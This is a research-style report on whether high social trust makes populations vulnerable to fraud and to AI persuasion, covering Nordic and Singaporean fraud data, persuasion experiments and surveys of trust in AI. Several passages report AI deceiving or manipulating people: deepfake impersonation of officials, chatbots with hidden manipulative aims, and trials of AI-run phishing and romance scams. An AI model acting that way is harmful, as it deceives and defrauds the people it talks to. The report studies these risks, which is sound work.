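Nordic police blame trust for fraud in the region, which is a better test of generalized trust than Singapore because Nordic people trust strangers as well as the state. But Økokrim, Norway's economic crime authority, also lists other attractions, such as wealth and open registers, that would draw criminals even if people were less trusting. A high Nordic fraud total could not show whether trust or one of these other factors was responsible.

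Comparisons within the region would help with some of these problems. For example, researchers could compare Norwegians before and after a change in the rules on instant loans, while trust stayed about the same. To isolate the effect of trust, they would need to compare Sweden with an equally rich and digitised country whose people distrust one another. South Korea is fairly close to Sweden in wealth and digitisation, and its share of victims was less than a third of South Africa's, but it also differs from Sweden in language, policing and the kinds of scam its people face.

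Sweden's pattern of low exposure and high loss resembles Iceland's early experience of online scams. If inexperience is the cause, Sweden's rate of loss should fall as Swedes encounter more fraud, even if they trust one another as much as before.

### Explanations other than trust

Two common measures of fraud are the number of victims and the amount of money lost. People in poorer countries are victims more often, but people in richer countries have more to lose each time. Since high-trust countries are generally richer, they tend to look safe when ranked by number of victims and exposed when ranked by money lost. Much of the disagreement about these countries may come from quoting only one of the rankings.

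Payment systems matter because a transfer that arrives in seconds is hard to recall. Houtti and colleagues cite a finding by Britain's payments regulator that 0.1% of fast payments in 2021 were fraudulent, compared with a global average of 0.03% for card transactions. This exposure extends to the survey's poorer countries, where victims were more likely to have paid by mobile phone.

Digital services also bring people into contact with fraudsters. A 2020 European Commission survey found more exposure to fraud in countries where more people shop online. In the first half of 2026, 89% of Singapore's scams began on an online platform, so a distrustful population that spent as much time online would encounter many of the same fraudsters.

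Criminals adapt to local weaknesses, and trust is only one of these. In the survey, scams that promised work or profits were much more common in poorer countries (their prevalence had a correlation of −0.90 with national income). Houtti and colleagues link South Africa's many job scams to an unemployment rate of about 32%. The most common type of scam was the fake lottery or prize in Indonesia and impersonation in South Korea. Woon describes syndicates elsewhere in Asia that employ large numbers of people specifically to target Singaporeans. Herley's model would predict such targeting wherever victims are profitable enough, whether because they are trusting or rich.

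Language probably affects who receives scam calls. A syndicate that recruits English and Mandarin speakers can reach most Singaporeans, whereas few criminals abroad speak Icelandic. Small languages may have shielded Nordic countries, and fluent machine translation would remove that protection regardless of how trusting the speakers are.

Reporting rates distort police figures, and trust may directly affect those rates. Among people who told someone about a scam, 57% of South Koreans and 16% of South Africans told the authorities. If the two countries had equal amounts of fraud and equal numbers of people who told someone, South Korean police would record about 3.6 times as many cases. People who trust the police have more reason to report, so a country with high institutional trust could appear to have more fraud only because more of its victims report it. For Singapore, the Ministry of Home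 Affairs' *Measures to Address Underreporting of Scam Cases* (2025) states that the ministry has no estimate of unreported cases, while Firstpost quotes the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an international anti-fraud body, as putting them above 67%.

### Heavy fraud where trust is low

Some of the worst fraud happens in places where few people trust strangers. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimated that Kenya and Brazil each lost more than 3% of their national income to scams in 2023. However, Houtti and colleagues warn that international reports of this kind do not use representative samples.

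Albania is the most extreme example. *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (Christopher Jarvis, International Monetary Fund, 2000) reports that about two-thirds of the population put money into the schemes, which at their peak owed investors almost half the country's annual output. When the schemes failed in 1997, the government fell, and some 2,000 people died in the violence that followed.

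Jarvis blamed weak banks, poor government and people's unfamiliarity with financial markets after decades of communism. In recent surveys, fewer than one Albanian in ten has said that most people can be trusted, but losing their savings may have made Albanians less trusting than they were in 1996. Either way, people hardly needed to trust strangers, because they could see relatives and neighbours receiving their monthly payments.

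### How much of this fraud uses AI

Singapore's official statistics do not show what share of fraud involves AI. In July 2026 a member of parliament asked how many police reports involved AI-generated impersonations of public figures, businesses or government agencies. The Ministry of Home Affairs replied in *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026) that the police do not track this number. Identifying AI-generated material usually takes a detailed forensic examination, which many investigations do not need and which may be inconclusive.

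A scam in Singapore shows what AI can add to fraud. The Singapore Police Force (2026) warned in May of scammers who posed on WhatsApp as the Secretary to the Cabinet and invited people to an online meeting with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. One target received an email asking for urgent funds because of events in the Strait of Hormuz. The email came with a letter of guarantee, apparently signed by Wong, promising repayment within 15 business days. The scammers also asked for a signed non-disclosure agreement, which would discourage a victim from seeking a second opinion. The police later obtained a recording of one such meeting and found that it used deepfakes (AI-generated images or video of real people) to impersonate senior officials, according to *Singapore Police detail deepfake Zoom scam impersonating senior government officials* (2026).

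Such a meeting exploits institutional trust far more persuasively than a stranger on the phone, but the police figures do not show whether it is typical. AI may have caused much of the 2025 surge in scams by false officials, or very little of it. Total losses have fallen since 2024, but the authorities were also blocking more scams over that period, so the fall does not show that AI is harmless. Police could learn something about AI's role by asking every victim whether they saw or heard someone they recognised, although victims who spoke only to an unfamiliar voice would seldom know whether it was human.

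## Experiments on AI persuasion and the role of trust

Police often cannot tell whether a fraud involved AI, but researchers can use experiments to measure how much an AI changes people's minds. Participants typically rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with a chatbot, and rate it again. The AI's effect is how many more points their ratings change than those of a control group that chatted about something else. In a few of these experiments, participants also reported how much they trusted AI, institutions or other people.

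### How persuasive AI is

Older language models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, or half a point on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation.

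Developers can make a model more persuasive without making it larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The same methods made the models' claims less accurate.

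Newer models are more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several recent models with human persuaders on ten British policy questions, without telling participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The AI moved participants' views by about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
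|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The humans could win cash prizes, and the debaters spent about eight paid hours on research. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under those limits.

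The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. In another of the experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This decline is somewhat reassuring for politics but less so for fraud, because a victim who reconsiders a month later has already sent the money.

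Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". Because participants detected falsehoods so poorly, suspicion could protect them only by making them discount true claims as well.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether 14 characteristics of the participants changed the AI's lead over humans. Only two did, with a larger lead among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position and among those who knew less about the issue. However, if trust made people equally easier for humans and AI to persuade, the lead would not change, so these tests could miss an effect of trust.

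### Trust and conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the first large experiment to link trust with AI persuasion. In it, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, or about eight minutes. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. Unlike opinions on British policy, these beliefs showed no sign of returning to their old level after two months.

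Costello and colleagues tested many participant characteristics together, including age, education, politics and religiosity. Only trust in generative AI and institutional trust were consistently associated with a larger effect. The second study also included a question on generalized trust, which did not stand out in this way.

Distrust of AI reduced the effect without removing it. The researchers used machine learning to estimate the effect for different kinds of participant, and the estimates for those with minimal trust in AI ranged from about 7 to 14 points, with a median of 9.8. Rand said in Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) that the chatbot approach "still works even for people who strongly distrust AI".

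Being easier to persuade was an advantage in this experiment. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Trusting participants therefore gave up poorly founded beliefs more readily, which is the opposite of being exploited. But they might also adopt false beliefs more readily if an AI argued for them. Later work by Costello, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. To learn whether trust makes people exploitable, researchers would need to know whether it increases that effect.

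The order of the questions also weakens the result for institutional trust. Participants answered the questions about trust in AI before the conversation, but those about institutional and generalized trust after it. The conversation may have raised their trust, just as being defrauded may lower a victim's, because someone who stops believing that the government planned the 9/11 attacks has a good reason to trust it more.

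Suppose that 200 people with such a belief talk to the AI, and half of them trust institutions. The AI persuades 40% of each half, so trust makes no difference. Half of the distrustful people it persuades then start to trust institutions. A survey taken afterwards would find 120 trusting people, of whom 60 (50%) had changed their minds, and 80 distrustful people, of whom 20 (25%) had. Trust would falsely appear to double the AI's success rate.

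Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. It makes the people who argued with the AI similar to the control group at the start, but if the conversation changes who counts as trusting, the trusting members of each group may no longer be similar. Some evidence suggests that such conversations do change trust. In an additional sample of 101 people, trust in AI rose by 0.45 standard deviations after the debunking conversation, although that sample had no control group.

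Asking about trust beforehand avoids reverse causation, but people who trust AI may still differ from others in relevant ways, such as being more open to evidence from any source. Costello and colleagues adjusted for many characteristics but could not rule out unmeasured differences.

### Trust in a particular chatbot

Two smaller experiments in 2026 measured trust in the chatbot that participants talked to. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced GPT-4o to 403 American adults as either an American product called DiscoveryAI or a Chinese one called ZhengheAI. Participants rated their trust in it, then argued with it about government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

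Participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's side, whichever name it had. There was no control group, so some of this movement might have happened without any argument. Participants trusted the "Chinese" model's honesty and good intentions 0.26 standard deviations less, but trusted its competence equally.

The researchers assigned the names at random, so this is close to an experiment on trust itself. Lower trust did not make the chatbot noticeably less persuasive, but the change in trust was small. If a full standard deviation of trust were worth 4 points of persuasion, a drop of 0.26 standard deviations would reduce the chatbot's effect by only about 1 point. The study could rule out only differences larger than roughly 5 points, so it would not have detected this one.

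Liu and colleagues also tested whether individual participants who trusted the chatbot more changed their minds more. In three of the four combinations of name and topic, they did not. In the fourth, where a "Chinese" model discussed surveillance, trust in its competence was associated with more persuasion (a standardised coefficient of 0.24) and trust in its intentions with less (−0.28). The researchers suggest that people who thought the model was sincere may have seen it as a sincere agent of a rival country. The result could also be due to chance, because two kinds of trust in four groups make eight tests, and eight independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time.

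The second experiment concerned advice on an unfamiliar subject. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 British adults whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers had invented the dispute, so neither side was right. After the assistant made its argument, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it.

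The study varied whether the assistant praised participants' questions and used emojis, and whether it related its explanations to their job or hobbies. Each feature on its own made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, measured by participants' confidence in the experts, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. The study could not reliably detect effects this small, so they may be overestimates.

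Yazan and colleagues then tested whether the features affected persuasion by changing trust. They found no sign of this, since neither feature measurably affected trust. Participants who considered the assistant competent lost more confidence in the experts, but those who felt emotionally comfortable relying on it lost less. The two coefficients, 0.196 and −0.200, almost cancel out, so a participant who scored one standard deviation higher than another on both kinds of trust would be expected to lose about as much confidence. Participants answered the trust questions after making their decision, and the researchers say that their results cannot establish trust as a cause.

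| Kind of trust | When participants were asked | Link with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI (Costello and colleagues) | Before | Larger effect with more trust, but a median of 9.8 points even with minimal trust |
| Institutions (Costello and colleagues) | After | Larger effect with more trust |
| Most people (Costello and colleagues) | After | No consistent link |
| The chatbot's competence and intentions (Liu and colleagues) | Before | None in three groups; 0.24 and −0.28 in the fourth |
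| The assistant's competence and emotional comfort with it (Yazan and colleagues) | After | 0.196 and −0.200 |

Nor did trust in AI predict persuasion in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on teaching people how language models work.

Giving people a specific reason to distrust a chatbot has a clearer effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which some participants read that a chatbot was politically biased before it tried to correct a misconception they held. The warning made the chatbot less persuasive. Among participants who read the stronger version, ratings of its persuasiveness fell by 0.31 standard deviations, but general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10. Participants seem to have revised their view of this chatbot much more than their view of AI chatbots in general. The warning also made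 people more likely to keep a mistaken belief.

Trust in a particular source can also grow with experience. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models became more persuasive after a record of helpful answers, while human persuaders with such a record became barely more persuasive. A dishonest operator could exploit this by giving good advice until the stakes are high and then giving bad advice.

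### Why these experiments could easily miss an effect of trust

An experiment large enough to show that AI persuades people may be far too small to show that it persuades trusting people more. If researchers assign half of N people to a persuasive conversation and half to a neutral one, and the answers in each group have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the AI's estimated effect is 2σ/√N. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary by chance.

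To study trust, the researchers must estimate the effect separately among trusting and suspicious people and subtract one from the other. Each estimate now rests on half as many participants, and the errors of both estimates add to the uncertainty. If the two groups are equal in size, the standard error of the difference is

√[(2σ/√(N/2))² + (2σ/√(N/2))²] = 4σ/√N

This is twice the earlier figure. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference as large as the AI's whole effect takes four times as many people as detecting the effect itself. Detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many.

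For example, let σ be 20 points and the AI's average effect 12 points. By the usual standard of an 80% chance of detection, about 90 participants are enough to show that the AI persuades people. If trusting people move by 14 points and suspicious people by 10, showing that difference takes

(2.8 × 4 × 20 / 4)² ≈ 3,100 participants

Measuring trust on a scale instead of dividing people into two groups would reduce this number somewhat, but an imprecise survey question would increase it.

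The samples of about 400 in the two 2026 experiments are therefore small for this purpose. Liu and colleagues planned their sample to detect a small interaction, but their analysis of trust split it into four groups of around 100 people. With groups of that size, an analysis can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.28 or more. Costello and colleagues' study was much larger, which may be one reason it found a link with trust in AI when the smaller ones found no consistent pattern.

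### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

Telling people that a conversation partner or message is AI has so far made little difference to persuasion, which suggests that persuasion does not depend heavily on trust in AI. Costello and colleagues told all their participants that they were talking to an AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a later experiment with 955 people in which the conversations also worked when participants thought their partner was human. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

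Telling people that the AI is trying to persuade them hasn't helped them resist it either. Nautilus describes a follow-up in which the AI was just as persuasive even though participants knew it would try to talk them out of their conspiracy theory and were asked to argue back. *Just the facts* reports an experiment that tested eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted in most of them. An announced intention to persuade may weaken persuasion less than an accusation of political bias, which gives people a reason to doubt the facts themselves.

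A label that has no effect on average could still affect individuals. It might make an argument more convincing to people who trust AI and less convincing to those who don't, and the two effects could cancel out. Researchers could test whether trust in AI still predicts persuasion when participants believe they are talking to a person. If it does, the questions about trust in AI are probably measuring something broader, such as openness to new evidence.

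More specific disclosures work much better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them saw on-screen disclosures of the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives as the conversation went on. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim. However, the experiment included no honest chatbot, so it cannot show whether the disclosures helped people tell manipulative chatbots from honest ones or just made them quicker to suspect any chatbot.

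### Trials of AI-run scams

Fraud differs from political argument in that the speaker lies about who they are and asks for something. A few researchers have tested AI as the fraudster on people who had agreed to take part in a study. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent personalised phishing emails to some of their 101 participants. Among those who received emails produced by AI without human help, 54% clicked on the link. Emails by human experts did equally well, and 12% of a control group clicked on the link in ordinary spam.

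In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gilad Gressel and colleagues (2025) studied how scammers slowly build a relationship with a victim before many investment frauds. Participants exchanged messages for a week with an AI and with a human operator, without knowing which was which. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% with the human's.

Neither trial set out to compare trusting people with suspicious ones. Gressel and colleagues measured trust that resulted from the conversations, so their trial shows that an AI can win trust but not which people give it most readily. The phishing trial was too small for such a comparison. Even if all 101 participants had received the same email, the more trusting half would have had to click about 28 percentage points more often for the trial to detect the difference reliably. Clicking on a link is also a much smaller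 step than transferring savings.

Still, these trials are closer to the harm that concerns police, and they depend on generalized or institutional trust rather than trust in AI. Measuring both kinds of trust a few weeks before such a trial would be fairly cheap.

### Comparing trusting and distrustful populations

No published experiment appears to have compared how much AI persuades people in high-trust and low-trust countries. Costello et al. and Liu et al. studied Americans, while Yazan et al. studied people in Britain, and neither country is near the extremes of social trust. Comparing their results would reveal little anyway, because the experiments used different models, topics and questions.

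A proper comparison would use the same AI, instructions and topics in every country, with equally fluent conversation in each language. Researchers would measure generalized trust, institutional trust and trust in AI in a separate survey several weeks beforehand, so that the questions did not make participants wary. They would then randomly assign participants to a persuasive or a neutral conversation.

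The AI should argue for true claims with some participants and for false ones with others. If people in trusting countries were persuaded more by both, that would suggest they need more reason to become suspicious, whereas a larger effect for true claims alone would suggest they are better at telling true from false. Researchers would have to weigh any extra harm from the false claims against what people gained from the true ones. They could also vary whether the AI presented itself as a stranger, a public body or an AI, to see which kind of trust mattered in each case.

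As with fraud, a useful comparison would need dozens of countries, including rich but fairly distrustful ones such as Italy and France. Testing 1,000 people in each of 30 countries would take 30,000 participants, less than half the number in the 2025 political-persuasion experiments.

Researchers could also use the same data to compare more and less trusting people within each country. With 30,000 participants and the same standard deviation of 20 points, they could detect a difference of about 1.3 points between the two groups.

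## Surveys of whether trusting populations trust AI more

Trust can affect whether people ask an AI for advice and whether they believe its answers. High social trust would make a population more vulnerable to bad AI advice if trust in people or institutions carried over to AI. Surveys show that, within a country, people who trust others or institutions more tend to trust AI slightly more, but the countries with the most social trust are often among those that trust AI least.

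### Trust in AI across 47 countries

The widest comparison comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Each respondent read about generative AI, healthcare AI, hiring AI or AI in general, then said how willing they were to rely on its output, share information with it and trust it. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI. The share was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones.

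The following table sets these figures beside Pew Research Center's figures for generalized trust.

| Country | Most people can be trusted (%) | Willing to trust AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 83 | 36 |
| Netherlands | 79 | 33 |
| Canada | 73 | 34 |
| Germany | 72 | 32 |
| Japan | 65 | 28 |
| United Kingdom | 64 | 42 |
| United States | 55 | 41 |
| France | 44 | 33 |
| Italy | 43 | 40 |
| India | 38 | 76 |
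| Brazil | 22 | 55 |
| Mexico | 18 | 51 |
| Turkey | 14 | 56 |

Across these 13 countries the correlation is −0.68, so countries where people trust one another more tend to trust AI less. Wealth may explain much of this. Among the nine advanced economies the correlation is only −0.32, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the same survey, suggests that AI offers people in emerging economies greater relative benefits. For example, a chatbot's medical advice is worth more to someone who lives far from a doctor.

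The samples may exaggerate the gap. In emerging economies, the online panels contained too many graduates, and such panels also tend to be more urban and affluent than the population. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. However, they did not report adjusting for income, and high earners were about twice as likely as low earners to trust AI.

The Nordic countries usually rank near the top of international surveys of social trust, but they differ widely in their trust in AI:

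| Country | Willing to trust AI (%) | Rank among 47 countries | Adequacy of AI safeguards (average out of 7) | Has had AI training (%) | Uses AI at least every few months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 54 | 10th | 4.3 | 42 | 71 |
| Denmark | 41 | joint 27th | 3.7 | 34 | 57 |
| Sweden | 36 | joint 34th | 3.3 | 24 | 49 |
| Finland | 25 | 47th | 3.3 | 31 | 55 |

Norwegians are more than twice as likely as Finns to trust AI, and social trust can hardly explain the difference. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that Norwegians' high trust in AI may reflect their training in it, their use of it at work, their awareness of AI laws and their trust in the government's use of it.

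### Confidence in how AI is governed

The survey's researchers also built a statistical model of what predicts an individual's trust in AI. A larger coefficient means a closer link with trust when the other three predictors stay the same. The coefficients were 0.62 for confidence in institutions and safeguards, 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for concern about risks.

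The first predictor is narrower than general institutional trust. It combines the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence in governments, technology companies, universities and others to use AI in the public interest. A Finn could trust the police and courts completely and still think parliament has not yet regulated chatbots properly.

The coefficient of 0.62 may also be partly circular, because one item measured whether respondents thought there were enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, and agreeing with that is close to saying that they trust it. A single survey also cannot show which attitude came first, since people who find a chatbot useful may then conclude that the rules are adequate.

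### Denmark and Romania

*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) tested whether general trust in institutions carries over to AI by comparing the European Union's heaviest and lightest users of generative AI. It combined Eurostat's population survey on AI use, the Melbourne survey on trust in AI, and Eurobarometer polls on trust in institutions. The last two each had about 1,000 respondents per country.

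| Measure | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the past three months, 2025 | 48.4% | 17.8% |
| Tends to trust the national government, 2026 | 59% | 31% |
| Tends to trust parliament, 2026 | 67% | 25% |
| Tends to trust the legal system, 2026 | 90% | 45% |
| Trust in AI, average out of 7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Willing to trust AI | 41% | 45% |
| Thinks AI laws and safeguards are adequate | 36% | 47% |
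| Has confidence in the government's use of AI | about 71% | about 43% |
| Views robots and AI at work positively, 2024 | 86% | 55% |

Danes are 28 to 45 percentage points more likely than Romanians to trust their institutions, yet they trust AI no more than Romanians do. Romania's four-point lead in willingness to trust AI may not be real, because the gap has a margin of error of about four points and 56% of the Romanian sample had degrees, compared with 45% of the Danish one.

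Lucau and colleagues argue that the two kinds of trust rest on different judgments. Trust in a parliament depends mainly on whether its members seem honest and well-meaning. Trust in AI also depends on whether the system works and on the intentions of the companies that build it and the authorities that regulate it. Trusting the courts does little to help a Dane judge whether a chatbot is accurate. Danes also seem to distinguish between sources of information. In a Reuters Institute survey, 72% of Danes trusted the news in their country and 32% trusted ChatGPT.

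The comparison between Denmark and Romania can reverse depending on the measure. Danes are much more positive than Romanians about robots and AI at work. Romanians report slightly more AI use than Danes in the Melbourne survey (62% against 57%), although Eurostat finds far less use among Romanians. On Eurostat's 0–10 scale of trust in strangers, Romanians averaged 7.5 in 2025 and Danes 5.7, but the Danish average had dropped from 8.3 in 2013 to 5.5 in 2018, when there was a break in the series. Lucau and colleagues therefore do not use this scale to rank the two countries, and test only whether institutional trust carries over to AI.

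Two countries are enough to show that high institutional trust does not always bring high trust in AI, but too few to show how institutional trust and trust in AI are related in general.

### Trusting individuals within a country

Surveys of individuals find that some trust carries over to AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and report that institutional trust can act as a proxy for confidence in AI. Only about a tenth of those studies covered more than one country, so the literature mostly compares people living under the same institutions.

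In China the carry-over depends partly on who made the AI. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products, and asked them about the Chinese model DeepSeek and the American ChatGPT. Respondents rated each model's competence and their emotional trust in it, such as their willingness to share personal feelings, on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for people one standard deviation below and above the mean in institutional trust:

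| Rating | Institutional trust | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Competence | High | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Emotional trust | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Emotional trust | High | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People with high institutional trust rated both models higher, but the increase was two to three times as large for DeepSeek as for ChatGPT. If the pattern is general, a trusted government could make a domestic chatbot more credible, even one that gives bad advice. The overall correlations between institutional trust and trust in AI were modest, at 0.22 and 0.28, so one explains about 5% to 8% of the variation in the other.

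Even these figures may overstate how far general institutional trust carries over to trust in AI, because the questions were largely about AI policy, including one on whether the officials responsible for AI governance are trustworthy. The sample also included many students, whose average age was 19.

The best American data on generalized trust and attitudes to AI come from a small daily poll. Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, asked 8,551 adults between April 2024 and May 2026 whether they supported further development of AI. On a scale from −3 to 3, people who said that most people can be trusted averaged 1.11, and those who said that you can't be too careful averaged 0.89. The difference is reliable but small. It is about the same as the difference associated with one extra point on a 0–10 scale of willingness to take risks, and less than half the fall in average support over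 the two years. Jones did not adjust the comparison for education or income. Also, someone can support AI development without trusting a chatbot's answers.

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed newer World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Kenya and Indonesia. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In a model that pooled all the countries, people who considered others trustworthy were more likely to call AI good. But having more confidence in the government than others in the same country could predict a less favourable view of AI once the model controlled for other attitudes. The strongest predictor was optimism about science and technology.

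Flanders and Nungsari suggest that people who trust institutions may welcome AI because they expect those institutions to control it, while people who distrust institutions may welcome it as a replacement for biased or corrupt officials. Their survey cannot test either explanation, but they cite an earlier study of content moderation in which people who distrusted humans trusted AI more. If people commonly substitute AI for humans they distrust, bad AI advice could do particular harm in distrustful populations, where people trust fewer human advisers.

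### Why the two comparisons can disagree

A positive link between individuals is compatible with a negative link between countries. Suppose that 80% of people in a rich country are trusting, compared with 20% in a poorer one:

| | Trusting people who trust AI | Distrustful people who trust AI | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country (80% trusting) | 40% | 30% | 38% |
| Poorer country (20% trusting) | 65% | 55% | 57% |

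In both countries, trusting people are ten percentage points more likely than less trusting people to trust AI. Trust in AI is still 19 points lower in the more trusting country, because something else, such as the benefits people expect from AI, raises it among everyone in the poorer country.

Flanders and Nungsari found a reversal of this kind with optimism about science. In most of the 24 countries, people who were more optimistic about science than their compatriots thought better of AI. Yet the group of countries with the most favourable view of AI (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) was the least optimistic about science.

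The link between social trust and trust in AI among individuals suggests that trusting people may be slightly more willing than their neighbours to believe an AI adviser, but the comparison between countries gives no reason to expect Swedes to be more willing than Brazilians.

### Differences in how people answer

People in different countries may use the same scale differently. Some populations tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes, and others prefer the middle of the scale. A habit of agreeing would raise ratings of AI's dangers as well as its benefits, but this did not happen in the Melbourne survey. Nigerians averaged 5.3 out of 7 on trust in AI and Finns 3.2, while Nigerians rated its risks slightly lower (3.2 out of 5, against 3.4). A habit of agreeing therefore cannot explain the gap in trust, although a tendency to give optimistic answers might.

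Respondents' preference for the midpoint of a scale can distort percentages. Japan and France had the same average trust in AI, 3.5 out of 7, but 28% of Japanese respondents counted as willing to trust it, compared with 33% of French respondents. Small differences in national rankings therefore mean little.

Unfamiliarity with AI causes a larger problem in the World Values Survey. About 12% of respondents said they had never heard of AI, and Flanders and Nungsari left them out when calculating how many people viewed it favourably. The favourable views in countries such as Egypt and Indonesia therefore come only from people who knew enough to have an opinion. Morocco and Singapore recorded nobody who had never heard of AI, which may reflect how interviewers there asked the question.

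A single trust score can also hide mixed feelings. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) finds that trust in generative AI consists of several distinct judgments, including its competence, its good intentions and its risks, and that trust and distrust can coexist. Two countries with the same average score could therefore be vulnerable to different errors. People in one might accept false claims from a chatbot they consider competent, while people in the other might confide in a chatbot they consider kind.

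### Stated trust and use

People who trust AI use it more often. The correlation in the Melbourne survey is 0.48, so stated trust accounts for about 23% of the variation in use. Trust may encourage use, but good experiences with AI may also create trust.

Many people use AI without trusting it. In the same survey, 66% of respondents used AI at least every few months and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used AI without being willing to trust the kind they were asked about. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the share willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in two years, while the share of employees who used it at work rose from 54% to 67%. In Danish surveys cited by Lucau and colleagues, private use of generative AI rose from 33% to 62% between October 2023 and December 2025, but an index of trust in AI remained low.

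Low trust therefore does not keep a population away from AI advice. Danes are 2.7 times as likely as Romanians to use generative AI, according to Eurostat. If users in both countries consulted it equally often and accepted the same share of its errors, Danes would make 2.7 times as many AI-related mistakes per person, even though they trust AI no more than Romanians do. Greater skill or caution among Danish users could reduce that difference, but usage surveys do not record whether people check the answers.

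## Experiments on reliance on AI assistants

Experiments can show whether people accept an AI's mistakes, because researchers know the right answers and control the advice. In most of them, participants answer a question, see what the AI recommends, and then keep or change their answer.

### How researchers measure calibrated reliance

The simplest measure is how often people's final answers match the AI's. It is misleading, as Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explain, because a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore uses two rates that count only initial disagreements:

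relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

A perfectly calibrated person scores 100% on both. Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 questions and initially disagree with the AI on 40 of them. The AI is right about 20 of these and wrong about the other 20. Anna and Ben each switch to its answer 20 times.

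| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (out of 20) | 18 | 10 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (out of 20) | 2 | 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 90% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 90% | 50% |
| Disputed questions finally right (out of 40) | 36 | 20 |

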